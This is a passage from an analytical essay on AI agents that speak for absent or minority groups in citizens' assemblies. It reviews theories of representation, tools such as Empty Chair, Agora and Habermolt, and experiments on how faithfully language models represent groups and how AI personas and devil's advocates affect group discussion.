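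The political theorist Michael Saward describes representation as a claim to speak for a group, which an audience accepts or rejects. This account fits unelected speakers well. One example, which Dryzek and Niemeyer borrow from Saward, is the singer Bono, who said that he represented many Africans without a voice and added, "They haven't asked me to represent them." Salkin goes further, arguing that an audience can make someone a spokesperson just by treating them as one, for instance by relying on their word about what the group wants.

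Townsend and Lupin discuss cases in which others keep treating someone as a group's voice although neither that person nor the group agrees. At the bus table, a driver need only ask the one non-driver, "So what do your lot think?" An AI advocate would acquire this role even more easily. The organiser introduces it as the voice of non-drivers, and members start to treat its statements as evidence of what non-drivers want, even if no non-driver was involved. An audience's acceptance therefore explains how someone comes to speak for others, but it is a poor justification when the audience cannot tell whether the speaker represents them accurately.

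### Representing discourses instead of people

Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that a forum could represent discourses, which they define as shared ways of understanding an issue, each with its own assumptions about who can act and what motivates them. In the bus assembly, one discourse might treat transport as a service the county owes to everyone, and another might treat an empty bus as a waste of other people's taxes. The same person can agree with parts of both, as a non-driver who pays council tax might well do.

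Their main method for finding discourses, called Q methodology, works like this:

1. Researchers collect statements that people have actually made about the issue and choose 35 to 60 of them.
2. Perhaps several hundred people each sort the statements from "most agree" to "most disagree".
3. A statistical technique called factor analysis finds the main patterns in the rankings. Each pattern is treated as a discourse.
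4. The people whose own rankings lie closest to a pattern are candidates to represent it.

A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses, one of which favoured economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The two people whose views came closest to it were a student and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics. An organiser choosing by age, class or party would have had little reason to pick them.

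Under this scheme, whether a view is represented doesn't depend on how many people hold it. Dryzek and Niemeyer think proportional seats can even do harm, because a dominant view may crowd out the others. A forum of 15 to 20 people could cover every relevant discourse, which would largely solve the problem of the 3 per cent, at least for arguments.

The scheme also gives a lot of power to whoever runs the analysis. Dryzek and Niemeyer propose that the people closest to a discourse choose its representative, and that representatives who change their minds explain the change in terms that make sense within the discourse they started from. An outsider could check a transcript to see whether an explanation meets that standard, and an organiser could brief an AI with a discourse profile and test it the same way.

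A decision about transport can make people miss an evening class, but it has no such effect on a discourse. If an AI presents the view that transport is a public service, the members learn the reasoning behind that view, but not how many people in the county would be stuck at home. An honest organiser would call such an AI an advocate for a point of view and would not let it speak as "we non-drivers".

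### Alcoff's objection and the replies to it

Some critics doubt that anyone should speak for a minority or an absent group. The philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She observes that academics' position authorises them to describe other people's needs and goals, and she questions whether that authority is legitimate. One problem is that outsiders get things wrong. Another is that a privileged speaker, even when accurate, can reinforce the audience's habit of listening to people like the speaker instead of the people being spoken for.

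The second worry applies no matter how accurate an AI advocate is. If it argues the case for non-drivers more fluently than the woman whose mother has no smartphone, the other participants may start directing their questions to the AI, and she may conclude that her own halting version was not needed.

Declining to speak for others does not always let them speak for themselves. Alcoff's "The Problem of Speaking for Others" describes a white male theorist who was due to speak in a debate about postmodern politics. He announced that he did not feel able to speak for the feminist and postcolonial perspectives behind it, and gave a lecture on architecture instead. This disappointed the audience, which included many white women and members of oppressed minorities, and did not give anyone else a chance to speak.

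Salkin explains in Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* that her work grew partly out of Alcoff's essay. She would allow people to speak for oppressed groups, but thinks they have a duty to consult the people they represent, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. She also says an outsider may be acceptable or even preferable when members of the group have no access to the forum, find the task too great a burden, are likely to be discounted by the audience, ask for an outsider, or face serious harm if they identify themselves.

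Some groups, however, have been oppressed on the grounds that they could not govern themselves. Salkin sets a strong presumption against outsiders who speak for such a group without deferring to it. Only an outsider whom the group has authorised, and who is actively in conversation with it, can overcome that presumption. Others have often made decisions on those grounds for people with learning disabilities, many of whom depend on buses. An organiser who briefed an AI from research papers about them would fail Salkin's test, even if everything the AI said was true.

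Alcoff's objection is therefore strongest when the organiser uses an AI because it is less trouble than finding the people it speaks for, and much weaker when those people asked for the AI, told it what to say and can stop it.

### Groups that can be asked and groups that are hard to reach

Most non-drivers can be consulted, so the organiser could bring a dozen of them together to approve what the advocate will say, follow the discussion and correct the advocate when needed. This would only partly meet the demands for authorisation and accountability, because no membership list of non-drivers exists and twelve people cannot bind thousands. The AI should attribute its statements to "the twelve people we asked". If those twelve are willing to come to the assembly, it is hard to see why an AI should speak in their place, unless they want it to speak at five tables at once.

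Some people are harder to find, such as night-shift workers or undocumented migrants who work on farms. Often the difficulty is how the organiser looks for them. The Silicon Valley project sent application forms through about 80 social service agencies and community organisations and received 95 applications for its panel and control group. Salkin's exception for exposure applies to people who cannot safely appear. An AI could gather their anonymous accounts in several languages and relay them, much as the Irish assembly played recorded interviews with six women. The county could rarely check with these people whether the AI was representing them accurately, so the AI should report the full range of what they told it and make no concessions on their behalf.

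### Speaking for people who cannot answer

Future generations cannot authorise anyone to speak for them, and they cannot complain until it is too late. In Japan, the Future Design movement, which the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped to start, asks living people to speak on their behalf. In the town of Yahaba, some residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined they were living there in 2060. The two groups then negotiated over a common set of priorities. The 2060 group tended to favour more ambitious long-term plans.

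None of the usual grounds for representing others fits stand-ins for the town's residents of 2060 well. Nobody in 2060 chose them, and they have no experience of that year to share. Their audience can accept or reject what they say, but it knows no more about 2060 than they do. They come closest to representing a discourse, a way of looking at the town in which a decision's distant consequences count as much as its immediate ones. Others can check whether they stick to that outlook and whether their picture of the town agrees with forecasts of its population or the expected life of its water pipes, but not whether the people of 2060 will want what their stand-ins asked for. Those people will presumably disagree among themselves.

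Some of the people who will be affected by today's decisions in 2060 are already alive. A seventeen-year-old today will be in her early fifties by then. An organiser worried about the long term could begin by asking teenagers, who have a strong claim to speak about the middle of the century and usually have no vote.

Playing a future resident may also work differently from playing devil's advocate. Nemeth measured the effect on the people who listened. In Yahaba, the residents who took the role had to imagine the future themselves, and any change in outlook would begin with them. If an AI played the resident of 2060, the members would be listeners, like Nemeth's, free to discount a speaker who had been told what to argue. It might be more useful if the members played the part and the AI supplied the population forecasts.

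## How an AI advocate is briefed and how faithfully it represents

An AI advocate for non-drivers can argue only from its brief and from what its language model learned in training. To get a brief, an organiser can have a model guess who is missing, collect what real people have said, or ask people to instruct their own agents. The people represented contribute nothing when a model guesses, but those who instruct their own agents can read what was said for them and correct it.

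### A model guesses who is missing

The tool in *The Empty Chair* needs no contact with the people it represents. Its two designers, at MIT, had watched students in an earlier assembly struggle to play assigned characters, so they built software to do it. The software transcribes a discussion as it happens and then prompts GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, in three steps:

1. The model reads the transcript and a short description of the assembly, and invents three people whose views are missing. Each has a name, age, income, job, political leaning and life story. At least one must have little interest in the topic.
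2. The group picks one character. The model writes in the first person what this character agrees with, disagrees with and finds missing from the discussion, in about 150 words each.
3. The model writes a question that the character might ask an expert.

The designers tried this with 19 students in a three-day assembly on how their university should cut its emissions. The students had volunteered rather than being chosen by lottery, and they already cared about the subject. In four small groups, they spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts and another half-hour using the tool. Its characters were often small local business owners or university facilities staff. One student said that a character called Tony, a business owner, did care about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it.

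The students liked the tool, giving it an average of 6.16 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, apparently on a seven-point scale. They rated the AI's questions slightly lower, at 5.42. Two groups adapted questions about small businesses for the panel, but the students left out most of the others, and some complained that the questions were too general. This was partly because the designers' prompt told the model to keep them "relatively general".

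The four facilitators found the tool quick and easy to use, and one said it made the students more candid with each other. They also described some discomfort about mixing realism with fiction. One suggested presenting the exercise openly as role play, which people are used to.

After the trial, the students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability, but they had also spent the day in other discussions. The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether ordinary role play would have worked as well.

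The trial also did not measure fidelity. The ratings suggest that the students found the characters believable, but students who had never run a shop were in a poor position to judge whether Tony was accurate. The designers did not consult any business owners or university staff, although the facilities staff worked for the same university. A later abstract of *The Empty Chair* reports that participants and facilitators doubted whether language models could describe different groups accurately, especially already underrepresented groups.

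### Briefs made from what real people said

In *Filling the Empty Chair*, a master's thesis written with the city of Rotterdam, Blom (2025) based characters on several kinds of source material. Characters based on the official paperwork for a playground project were hard to check, because the paperwork might already have distorted what residents had said. A neighbourhood manager recognised the characters based on a documentary about her neighbourhood, but she called them the "usual suspects", the residents whom everyone hears from anyway.

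Blom then interviewed 12 young adults for about half an hour each and used a language model to turn the unedited transcripts into characters. In four sessions, about 28 civil servants chatted with the characters and then discussed with them what the city's neighbourhood centres should offer. When one group concentrated on social activities, a character called Daan objected that he mainly needed a quiet place to work. The civil servants recognised the need and adjusted their ideas.

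They also found that the characters soon began to repeat themselves. A character based on a half-hour interview must repeat itself, admit ignorance or make something up when asked about anything the interview didn't cover. Several civil servants worried about characters making things up. Blom thought that the answers generally matched the interviews, but Blom had also recruited the interviewees from a personal network, built the system, run the sessions and analysed the results. Civil servants who often met residents were probably better judges of the characters, and they tended to be more critical than those who rarely met residents.

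A system can avoid attributing invented statements to people by playing recordings of them. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed 90 people in the United States about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. A user writes a policy, and a language model reads each transcript and predicts that person's support for it from 0 to 100. The user can then click on a person and hear 60 to 90 seconds of the interview, which the model has selected to explain the predicted view.

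The predictions matched the interviewees' own votes 82 per cent of the time. But the interviewees had voted on only one proposal for each topic, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, while users can write any policy they like. The 82 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model predicts support for a rewritten policy. The model also picks clips that fit its prediction, so if the prediction is wrong, the user hears a real person seeming to argue for a policy which that person opposes. In a version of Agora about buses, a woman who mentioned that her son might like the booking app could be presented as supporting the minibuses.

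Agora is a tool people use alone to practise finding consensus. In an experiment with 44 students, those who could hear recordings said they understood other perspectives better than those who saw only predicted levels of support. Their policies also acknowledged more viewpoints.

An AI advocate can also be briefed with data from past assemblies. In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri models AI agents on how real assembly members reasoned and sets out to test whether the agents can reproduce that reasoning. This applies Dryzek and Niemeyer's idea of representing discourses, with a language model as the representative. Assembly data has an advantage over an ordinary opinion survey because assembly members have heard evidence and other people's arguments. However, an organiser would have to find a past assembly that considered a similar question.

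A pilot in *The Deliberative Deficit* included a check on the brief. One language model turned groups of similar survey answers into written profiles of what people valued. A second model then tried to infer from each profile which considerations had defined the group. If it failed, the profile had lost something important. The check is easy to run, but it covers only the brief, not what an advocate later says.

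An organiser can also build an advocate for a group from many individuals instead of one typical member. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes AI agents built from the parliamentary records of individual Swiss lawmakers, with each party's agents connected to represent the party as a whole. A charity could do something similar with interviews of non-drivers, which would keep their disagreements in the brief. Surveys can also supply the material, as they did for the Dutch personas in the next section.

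Longer interviews seem to help. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents based on two-hour interviews reproduced the interviewees' answers to a standard American survey 85 per cent as accurately as the interviewees did when they retook it two weeks later. But two hours is a lot to ask, and a non-driver who has the time might prefer to use it talking to the assembly.

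### People who brief their own agents

Dilys, the care worker who could not spare the days for the bus assembly, could instruct an agent herself. On Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues run, this takes four steps:

1. The agent interviews the user about his or her views.
2. It decides what is worth remembering and writes this into a text document, its memory, which it uses in every later deliberation.
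3. When it joins a deliberation, it writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. The user can send it to a particular deliberation after a further interview on the topic. It can also join others by itself, on a schedule that the user sets, if it judges that its memory tells it enough.
4. It ranks the group statements that agents have proposed, and may propose one of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winner.

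The first question an agent asks can lead it to misrepresent its user. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a parent whose agent asks about a ban on social media for children under 15. The parent leans towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

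The agents' opinions also tended to sound alike. Low and colleagues converted each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were within each deliberation, with 1 as the highest possible score. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is".

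Agents that users ran on outside systems, presumably with a wider range of language models, scored 0.747, so the quirks of one model probably don't explain the similarity. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view of a topic replaces the user's. Dilys's agent might remember a lot about night shifts but nothing about minibuses, and fill the gap with text about rural transport that is typical of language models.

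This evidence is limited because only 33 of the opinions followed a topic interview, and people who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree with each other. To check accuracy, researchers would have to compare each agent's opinion with one its user wrote independently.

Users can correct their agents, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have checked. To bring users back, the platform sends a weekly email about the action that seems most likely to have misrepresented them. An AI chooses that action by comparing what the agent did with the agent's memory, so it can't catch a mistake in the memory itself. Correcting the memory doesn't change the agent's earlier contributions to other deliberations.

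People may find it easier to judge their agents when they can watch them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had an AI interview each of 746 Americans and then speak for them in a discussion about how to divide a budget for AI safety. Participants rated the discussion as it happened, and they generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had not said anything they wouldn't have said.

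Even so, they preferred to speak for themselves, giving that an average rating of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for being represented. The agent's perceived accuracy explained almost none of the difference. Some complained that they had no control over the discussion, and one felt that the other agents had "steamrolled" theirs. An agent can therefore report someone's opinion correctly and still be a poor advocate. Low and Duys add that knowing what people would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for them.

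### A formal definition of faithful representation

Dilys's agent would be a perfect copy of her if it said exactly what she would have said at every point. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that this standard is too strict, because the agent could phrase her point differently without changing the result. They also argue that it is too loose, because small errors that look harmless in single remarks can add up as other people respond to them.

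They propose comparing outcomes instead. Suppose the group makes its decision once with Dilys and once with her agent, and she says how much she values each result. In simplified form, the agent's error is

the largest value of |V(Dilys) − V(agent)| across the decision procedures considered,

where V(Dilys) is the average value to her of the results when she takes part, and V(agent) is the average value to her when the agent does. If she would rate the results 70 out of 100 in the first case and 64 in the second, the error for that procedure is 6. A perfect representative has an error of zero under every procedure.

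Jarrett and colleagues used data from the Habermas Machine to test whether language models can stand in for participants. They trained models on some participants' critiques of draft group statements, then had the models write critiques on behalf of others. When these critiques replaced the real ones, the revised group statements were worth about as much to the participants as those revised using the real critiques. Critiques from models without this training produced noticeably worse results.

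Jarrett and colleagues used a separate AI model to estimate how much participants valued each statement, instead of asking them. They accept that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative. They built their agents to simulate decisions, for example when designing a procedure, and do not recommend using them to replace people in real decisions.

The outcome test can overrate an agent that represents a minority. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the Habermas Machine tended to disregard unusual critiques. Still, when they replaced only one person's critique with one from a model without the training, the estimated value of the result to that person fell, so the test did detect a poor representative. But if a procedure ignored Dilys completely, her agent could misrepresent her without affecting the result, and its measured error would be zero. In the bus assembly, where the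 drivers have enough votes to pass anything they agree on, a silent advocate for non-drivers might score as well as an excellent one.

Taking the largest error across several procedures helps with this, provided at least one of them gives minorities some influence. An organiser should also compare what the agent says with what the person it represents says. But when the agent represents a whole constituency, such as non-drivers, there is no single person to compare it with, and non-drivers disagree about what a good result would be.

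### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

Most of the evidence on how well AI represents groups comes from surveys and written answers, not from deliberation. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four language models to answer questions as members of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability. They also collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating that group, 3,200 people in all, to check which answers the AI's resembled more.

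On what life is like with impaired vision, the AI's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to those of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. One model playing such a person wrote, when asked about immigration, that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". The AI's answers were also significantly closer to the outsiders' in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people, which suggests that the problem is not confined to minorities.

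Wang and colleagues trace this to the models' training text. People rarely state their own identity when they write, so a passage that mentions blindness may well be by someone who can see. Similarly, White people seldom mention that they are White, and people of other races may be more likely to mention whiteness.

The models also left out much of the variety within each group. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so less common answers tend to disappear. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 usually covered only three points. Models playing non-binary people often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns, while one real participant said that either "he" or "they" was fine.

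Some remedies helped a little. Giving the model a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought its answers closer to those of real Black participants. Making the model's output more random was less useful, because the output became gibberish before it became as varied as people's answers.

Those models date from 2023, but the problem has persisted. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked the models to predict each person's answers. They compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same details. On American attitudes, the models at best matched the table. On values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Greater capability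 did not fix the problem in this test, though stronger models have appeared since.

The models' answers also greatly overstated the importance of identity. Americans' political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in their confidence in banks, but in the models' answers they explained up to 67 per cent. Flattening a group removes differences among its members, but it can also exaggerate the differences between groups in this way.

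Suppose equal numbers of drivers and non-drivers rate the minibus plan out of 100. The drivers average 60 and the non-drivers 40, so each group's average is 10 points from the overall average of 50. Individuals typically differ from their own group's average by 30 points. The share of the variation that driving explains is

10² / (10² + 30²) = 10 per cent.

Now suppose a model gets both averages right but reduces the typical difference within each group to 10 points. The share becomes

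10² / (10² + 10²) = 50 per cent.

Members who heard from this model would think that whether someone drives largely decides what they want from a bus service. Chen and colleagues found that models also made the gaps between group averages two to four times too wide.

Other work from 2026 also reports that AI models understate how much people vary. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which AI copies of individuals varied less than the real people on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the copies' answers correlated with those of their originals at only about 0.2. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* attributes some of the lost variety to the additional training that developers use to make models behave as intended. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), models reduced the spread of well-being but largely kept its socioeconomic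 pattern, so a model can reproduce the differences between groups while losing many of the differences within them.

These results should worry an organiser who plans to brief an advocate with only "you are a non-driver in a rural county". They are weaker evidence against advocates built from long interviews, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

### Wrong averages, lost disagreement and invented reasons

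An advocate for non-drivers can be wrong about what they want on average. To measure this, the organiser could survey a few hundred non-drivers, keep the results out of the brief, and ask the AI to predict them. Questions about trade-offs would be the most useful. If the AI predicts that 70 per cent would give up the Sunday service to save the school bus, and only 40 per cent say so, it is off by 30 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' lookup table suggests a minimum standard, which is that the AI should predict better than a simple table of past survey results. Otherwise, it adds no information about what non-drivers want.

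An AI advocate can represent a group's average opinion correctly but hide the disagreement within the group. Suppose half of non-drivers rate the minibuses at 90 because the new service would stop at their doors, and the other half rate them at 10 because they don't own smartphones. An AI that describes non-drivers as mildly undecided would match the average of 50 but describe none of them. The organiser could ask the AI to estimate how many non-drivers hold each position and compare its estimates with the survey. The organiser could also check whether the AI ever mentions a position that, say, one in ten non-drivers holds.

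A similarity score like Habermolt's can also reveal lost disagreement, but only if it is compared with a score for opinions the users wrote themselves. If the opinions of 50 agents are much more alike than those their 50 users wrote, the agents have lost some of the users' disagreement.

The AI can also report a group's position correctly but invent the reasons for it. It might report that most non-drivers oppose the minibuses, then explain that they would miss chatting to the regular drivers, when their worry is getting to hospital appointments on time. Members who believed the explanation might try to solve the wrong problem. A survey that asked only for people's opinions, and not their reasons, would not reveal the error.

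An auditor could catch invented reasons by looking for an interview passage that supports each reason the AI gives. The share of reasons without support is a simple measure, and recordings like Agora's would make the check easier. An unsupported reason may still be true, since nobody can interview every non-driver, but the AI should present it as a guess. The auditor could also mix the AI's reasons with reasons from real non-drivers, remove the labels, and ask other non-drivers which ones they would give. This test would also expose an advocate that quotes real people but selects only the reasons that suit its sponsor.

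Human advocates should take the same tests, because without their scores an organiser can't tell whether the AI's errors are unusually large. A charity director may also overestimate how far non-drivers agree, and a driver who tries to imagine their lives may do worse than the AI. A good score doesn't settle who is accountable for the AI's errors.

### Whether an imperfect prompt is better than silence

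A defender of tools like the Empty Chair could reply that an assembly needs a reminder that the missing people exist, not an accurate portrait of them. The students' question about the cost to small businesses was worth asking whether or not Tony resembled any real shopkeeper. The experiment on choosing a pilot gives this some support, since disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong.

The reply works best when the AI asks questions, and much less well when it makes claims about the people it represents. If the AI asks how people without smartphones would book a minibus, and the county already plans a telephone line, the members lose only a minute. If it says that non-drivers would happily give up the Sunday service, and the members believe it, they may cut a service that non-drivers depend on while thinking they have consulted them.

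Wang and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how much such an AI adds. If it mostly says what outsiders imagine, a table of eight drivers could do the same by imagining how they would manage without a car. The tool may still do this better, since its designers built it after seeing students struggle with role play. Their trial didn't compare the tool with role play, and they recommend that later studies do so.

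Organisers can also usually find real people to speak for a group instead of using an AI. The university could have invited someone from its facilities staff to spend half an hour with the students, and the bus assembly already has six non-drivers. One student warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and suggested that it should list missing points instead of inventing whole people. That would remove the invented life stories, although other students said that these made the concerns feel real.

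An organiser could test the reply by giving similar tables different kinds of help. Some tables would get no help, some a facilitator's question about who was missing, some an AI character, and some a list of points from interviews with non-drivers. Non-drivers would then read the transcripts and count how many of their concerns each table had noticed and how many false beliefs its members had formed about non-drivers.

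The organiser should also record how often each table asks to hear from an actual non-driver. If tables with an AI character ask less often than tables without one, the character has done harm by making participants think they have already heard from a non-driver.

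## Experiments with AI advocates and AI facilitators in group discussion

An AI character can change a discussion even if it misrepresents the people it speaks for. Several research teams have measured such changes in live groups. Xia and colleagues came closest to comparing an advocate with a facilitator. They had the same students talk once with an AI that argued for a missing view and once with one that looked for common ground.

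### How the Dutch comparison worked

Xia and colleagues chose two policies that divide Dutch opinion: making homeowners improve the energy performance of their houses, and building more wind farms in the North Sea. They drew their personas from a national consultation on climate policy, in which more than 12,000 people had given their backgrounds, attitudes and arguments. The system worked like this:

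1. A language model sorted the respondents' written arguments by topic.
2. A statistical method called k-means clustering put people with similar backgrounds, attitudes and arguments into the same cluster.
3. The language model wrote a persona for each cluster, covering its typical policy views, motivations, energy use at home and frustrations.
4. During a discussion, the AI compared the chat with the list of personas and picked the one that seemed most clearly missing.
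5. It assessed the discussion from that persona's point of view, noted objections that nobody had answered, and searched a library of documents for evidence about them.
6. It showed the group a card that introduced the persona and explained why the view was missing, then posted its counterarguments.

These personas have a firmer basis than the Empty Chair's characters, which a language model made up during the meeting. But each describes the typical member of a cluster. If a few hundred people with an unusual concern are grouped into a much larger cluster, no persona will show the AI that they are missing.

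The facilitator looked for common ground and remaining disagreements, summarised both, and suggested a compromise or a next step. It searched the same library for evidence, so any difference in the results is more likely to come from the two roles than from what each AI knew.

Sixteen students from a master's course took part, in four groups of four. Each group had two 15-minute sessions in an online chatroom, one with each AI, and discussed a different policy in each session. The order varied between groups. After every two and a half minutes of chat, the conversation froze for half a minute while the AI posted its message. The students stated their positions before and after each session.

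In this crossover design, every group used both AIs, so an unusually stubborn group can't make one look worse than the other. But each group also changed topic when it changed AI, so the topic may account for some of the difference between its sessions. For example, a group that became more extreme about wind farms with the facilitator might have done the same with the personas. Such topic effects would even out over many groups, but they may not over four.

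### What happened to the students' opinions

Xia and colleagues counted how many students moved further in the direction their group had leaned at the start. Fewer did so with the persona AI than with the other AI, and more kept their original position. About the same number moved against their group's leaning with each AI. The persona AI therefore seems to have kept some students from moving further toward their group's initial view, without persuading more of them to adopt the missing view.

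If one member moves away from the group's view and nobody moves towards it, the group's average shifts back towards the middle. Most of the groups with the persona AI shifted this way. Two of the four groups with the facilitator became more extreme, most clearly one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy beforehand.

These results fit the worry that a facilitator may strengthen social comparison by telling members what most of them think. But Xia and colleagues ran no sessions without an AI, so they can't show that the facilitator caused any polarisation. In the Deliberative Polls that Luskin and colleagues analysed, 45 per cent of group-issue pairs polarised without an AI. Those forums were very different from a student chatroom, but the share of groups that polarised in the chatroom, two out of four, was similar.

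Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive. The sample was small and consisted only of students. The groups' starting positions were uneven, and a group already near the end of a scale has little room to move further in that direction. The same groups appear in both sets of results, so the sets are not independent. The researchers want larger samples and formal significance tests before anyone relies on the difference.

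There is also some doubt about whether an AI in a public forum should try to reduce polarisation, because a group that opposes a bad policy more strongly after discussing it may have learned something. The rules for the neutral AI in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* forbid it from trying to make a participant less extreme.

### How the students rated the two AIs

After each session, the students rated the AI's effect on the discussion. The persona AI averaged 5.17 for balancing the arguments, against 3.98 for the facilitator. For reducing social comparison, the scores were 4.50 and 3.86.

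The first gap is larger but less surprising. The researchers had built the persona AI to bring in missing arguments, so the gap mainly shows that it worked as designed. The second gap is more informative, because students found it easier to express a view that differed from the group's when the persona AI was present. Xia and colleagues suggest that this effect was weaker because a persona lacks the social presence of a real group member.

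Students also said the persona AI helped them understand other opinions and think beyond their own interests, and that a few people dominated the discussion less. They were more satisfied overall with the sessions that used it, but did not report more respect or empathy for people who disagreed with them.

The facilitator was better at finding common ground, but this had little chance to matter in the experiment because the groups never had to decide anything together. The bus assembly has to agree on recommendations, and an AI that keeps raising new objections on the last afternoon could leave it with nothing to vote on. Xia and colleagues conclude that designers need to balance the two approaches.

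The persona AI also differs from an advocate for non-drivers. It chose which personas to use, kept a record of them, and looked for a new one in each round, so no group of people could count on more than one turn. An organiser can therefore learn more from the experiment about adding missing views in general than about permanently representing one group.

### Three seniors and one junior

The Dutch students had no power over each other, but in many groups people with a minority view keep quiet because disagreeing could have consequences for them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) recreated that pressure with 96 Korean adults in 24 groups.

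Each group had three seniors and one junior, with roles assigned at random. The seniors could decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, although everyone received the same pay in the end. Each group spent 20 minutes choosing an employee to promote and another 20 choosing a contractor. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one.

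Every group did one of the two tasks without an AI. For the other task, half the groups had an AI devil's advocate. After every eight messages, it identified what the majority favoured, then posted an agreeable comment about it and a question that might make people reconsider.

In the remaining 12 groups, the junior could also send private messages to the same devil's advocate, which rephrased them and posted them as its own opinions. Lee and colleagues call these "AI-mediated messages", but "relayed" is more accurate because the AI passed on one person's objections to the other three. This differs from the Habermas Machine's mediation, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their AI did not facilitate dialogue or resolve disputes.

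The juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Statement rated by the junior | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt comfortable expressing my opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| I felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| I influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| I was satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| I was satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

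### What the counterarguments changed

Juniors were considerably more satisfied when the AI argued against the majority. In interviews, participants described a more flexible atmosphere, and one junior was relieved not to be the only one who stood out. This fits what Nemeth says about breaking a majority's unanimity, and juniors benefited even though the AI's dissent was not sincere.

Across the experiment, about 80 per cent of the groups' decisions still matched what the seniors preferred. One junior said that if the outcome would be the same anyway, the group might as well decide without the AI. An organiser who looked only at satisfaction could conclude that the AI had helped the minority influence decisions, when it had mainly made them feel better about losing.

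Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, had already reported results from 12 groups with the counterargument AI. Satisfaction rose among both juniors and seniors, but the gain in psychological safety (how safe people feel speaking up) was not statistically significant. Both papers give identical psychological safety ratings with the AI, to two decimal places. They almost certainly describe the same 12 groups, so the 2026 paper does not independently confirm the earlier result.

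The overlap helps to explain an oddity in the table, where juniors seem to have felt slightly less comfortable with the counterarguments than without an AI. The "no AI" column averages all 24 juniors. According to the 2025 paper, the 12 who met the counterargument AI averaged only 3.67 without it, so their comfort rose a little, to 4.08. The other 12 must then have averaged 4.83 without an AI, because

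(3.67 + 4.83) / 2 = 4.25.

Their comfort fell to 3.17 with the relay, a drop of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the table suggests.

In the 2025 interviews, one senior said the AI was useful as a trigger at first, but that they tended to ignore it as the discussion went on. This happened within 20 minutes, so participants in a citizens' assembly, which lasts for days, might also come to ignore an AI.

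### Why the relay backfired

Lee and colleagues expected the relay to make juniors feel safer and participate more. Juniors wrote more with it, averaging 709 characters compared with 578 without an AI. But the evidence that it raised participation is weak, because they sent no more messages and the increase in characters was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fall in psychological safety was much clearer, although it was measured in only 12 juniors.

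The interviews suggest a reason for the fall. Seniors often paid the AI little attention. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. In the groups with counterarguments alone, this insulted no one because the AI had generated the objections itself. With the relay, a junior could watch the others dismiss her idea and could not defend it as her own without revealing that it had come from her.

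The relay was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the public chat, decide what to say privately, and wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on. One junior complained that the AI had made her idea sound too formal. Another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

Several of the seniors said they would have paid more attention to messages that seemed to come from a human. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) similarly found that people were less willing to adopt ideas from partners they believed were AI. This reluctance was weaker in groups where AI agents made up a large share of the members, but an assembly table would normally have only one AI agent.

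### The case against hiding the speaker

Everyone in the relay groups knew that an AI was taking part, and the chat labelled its messages. Only the junior knew that some of those messages came from her. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), by the same team, had proposed this arrangement. It makes sense because in a group of four with one known dissenter, the others can easily guess who sent an anonymous objection. When the AI also regularly raises objections of its own, the junior's are harder to identify.

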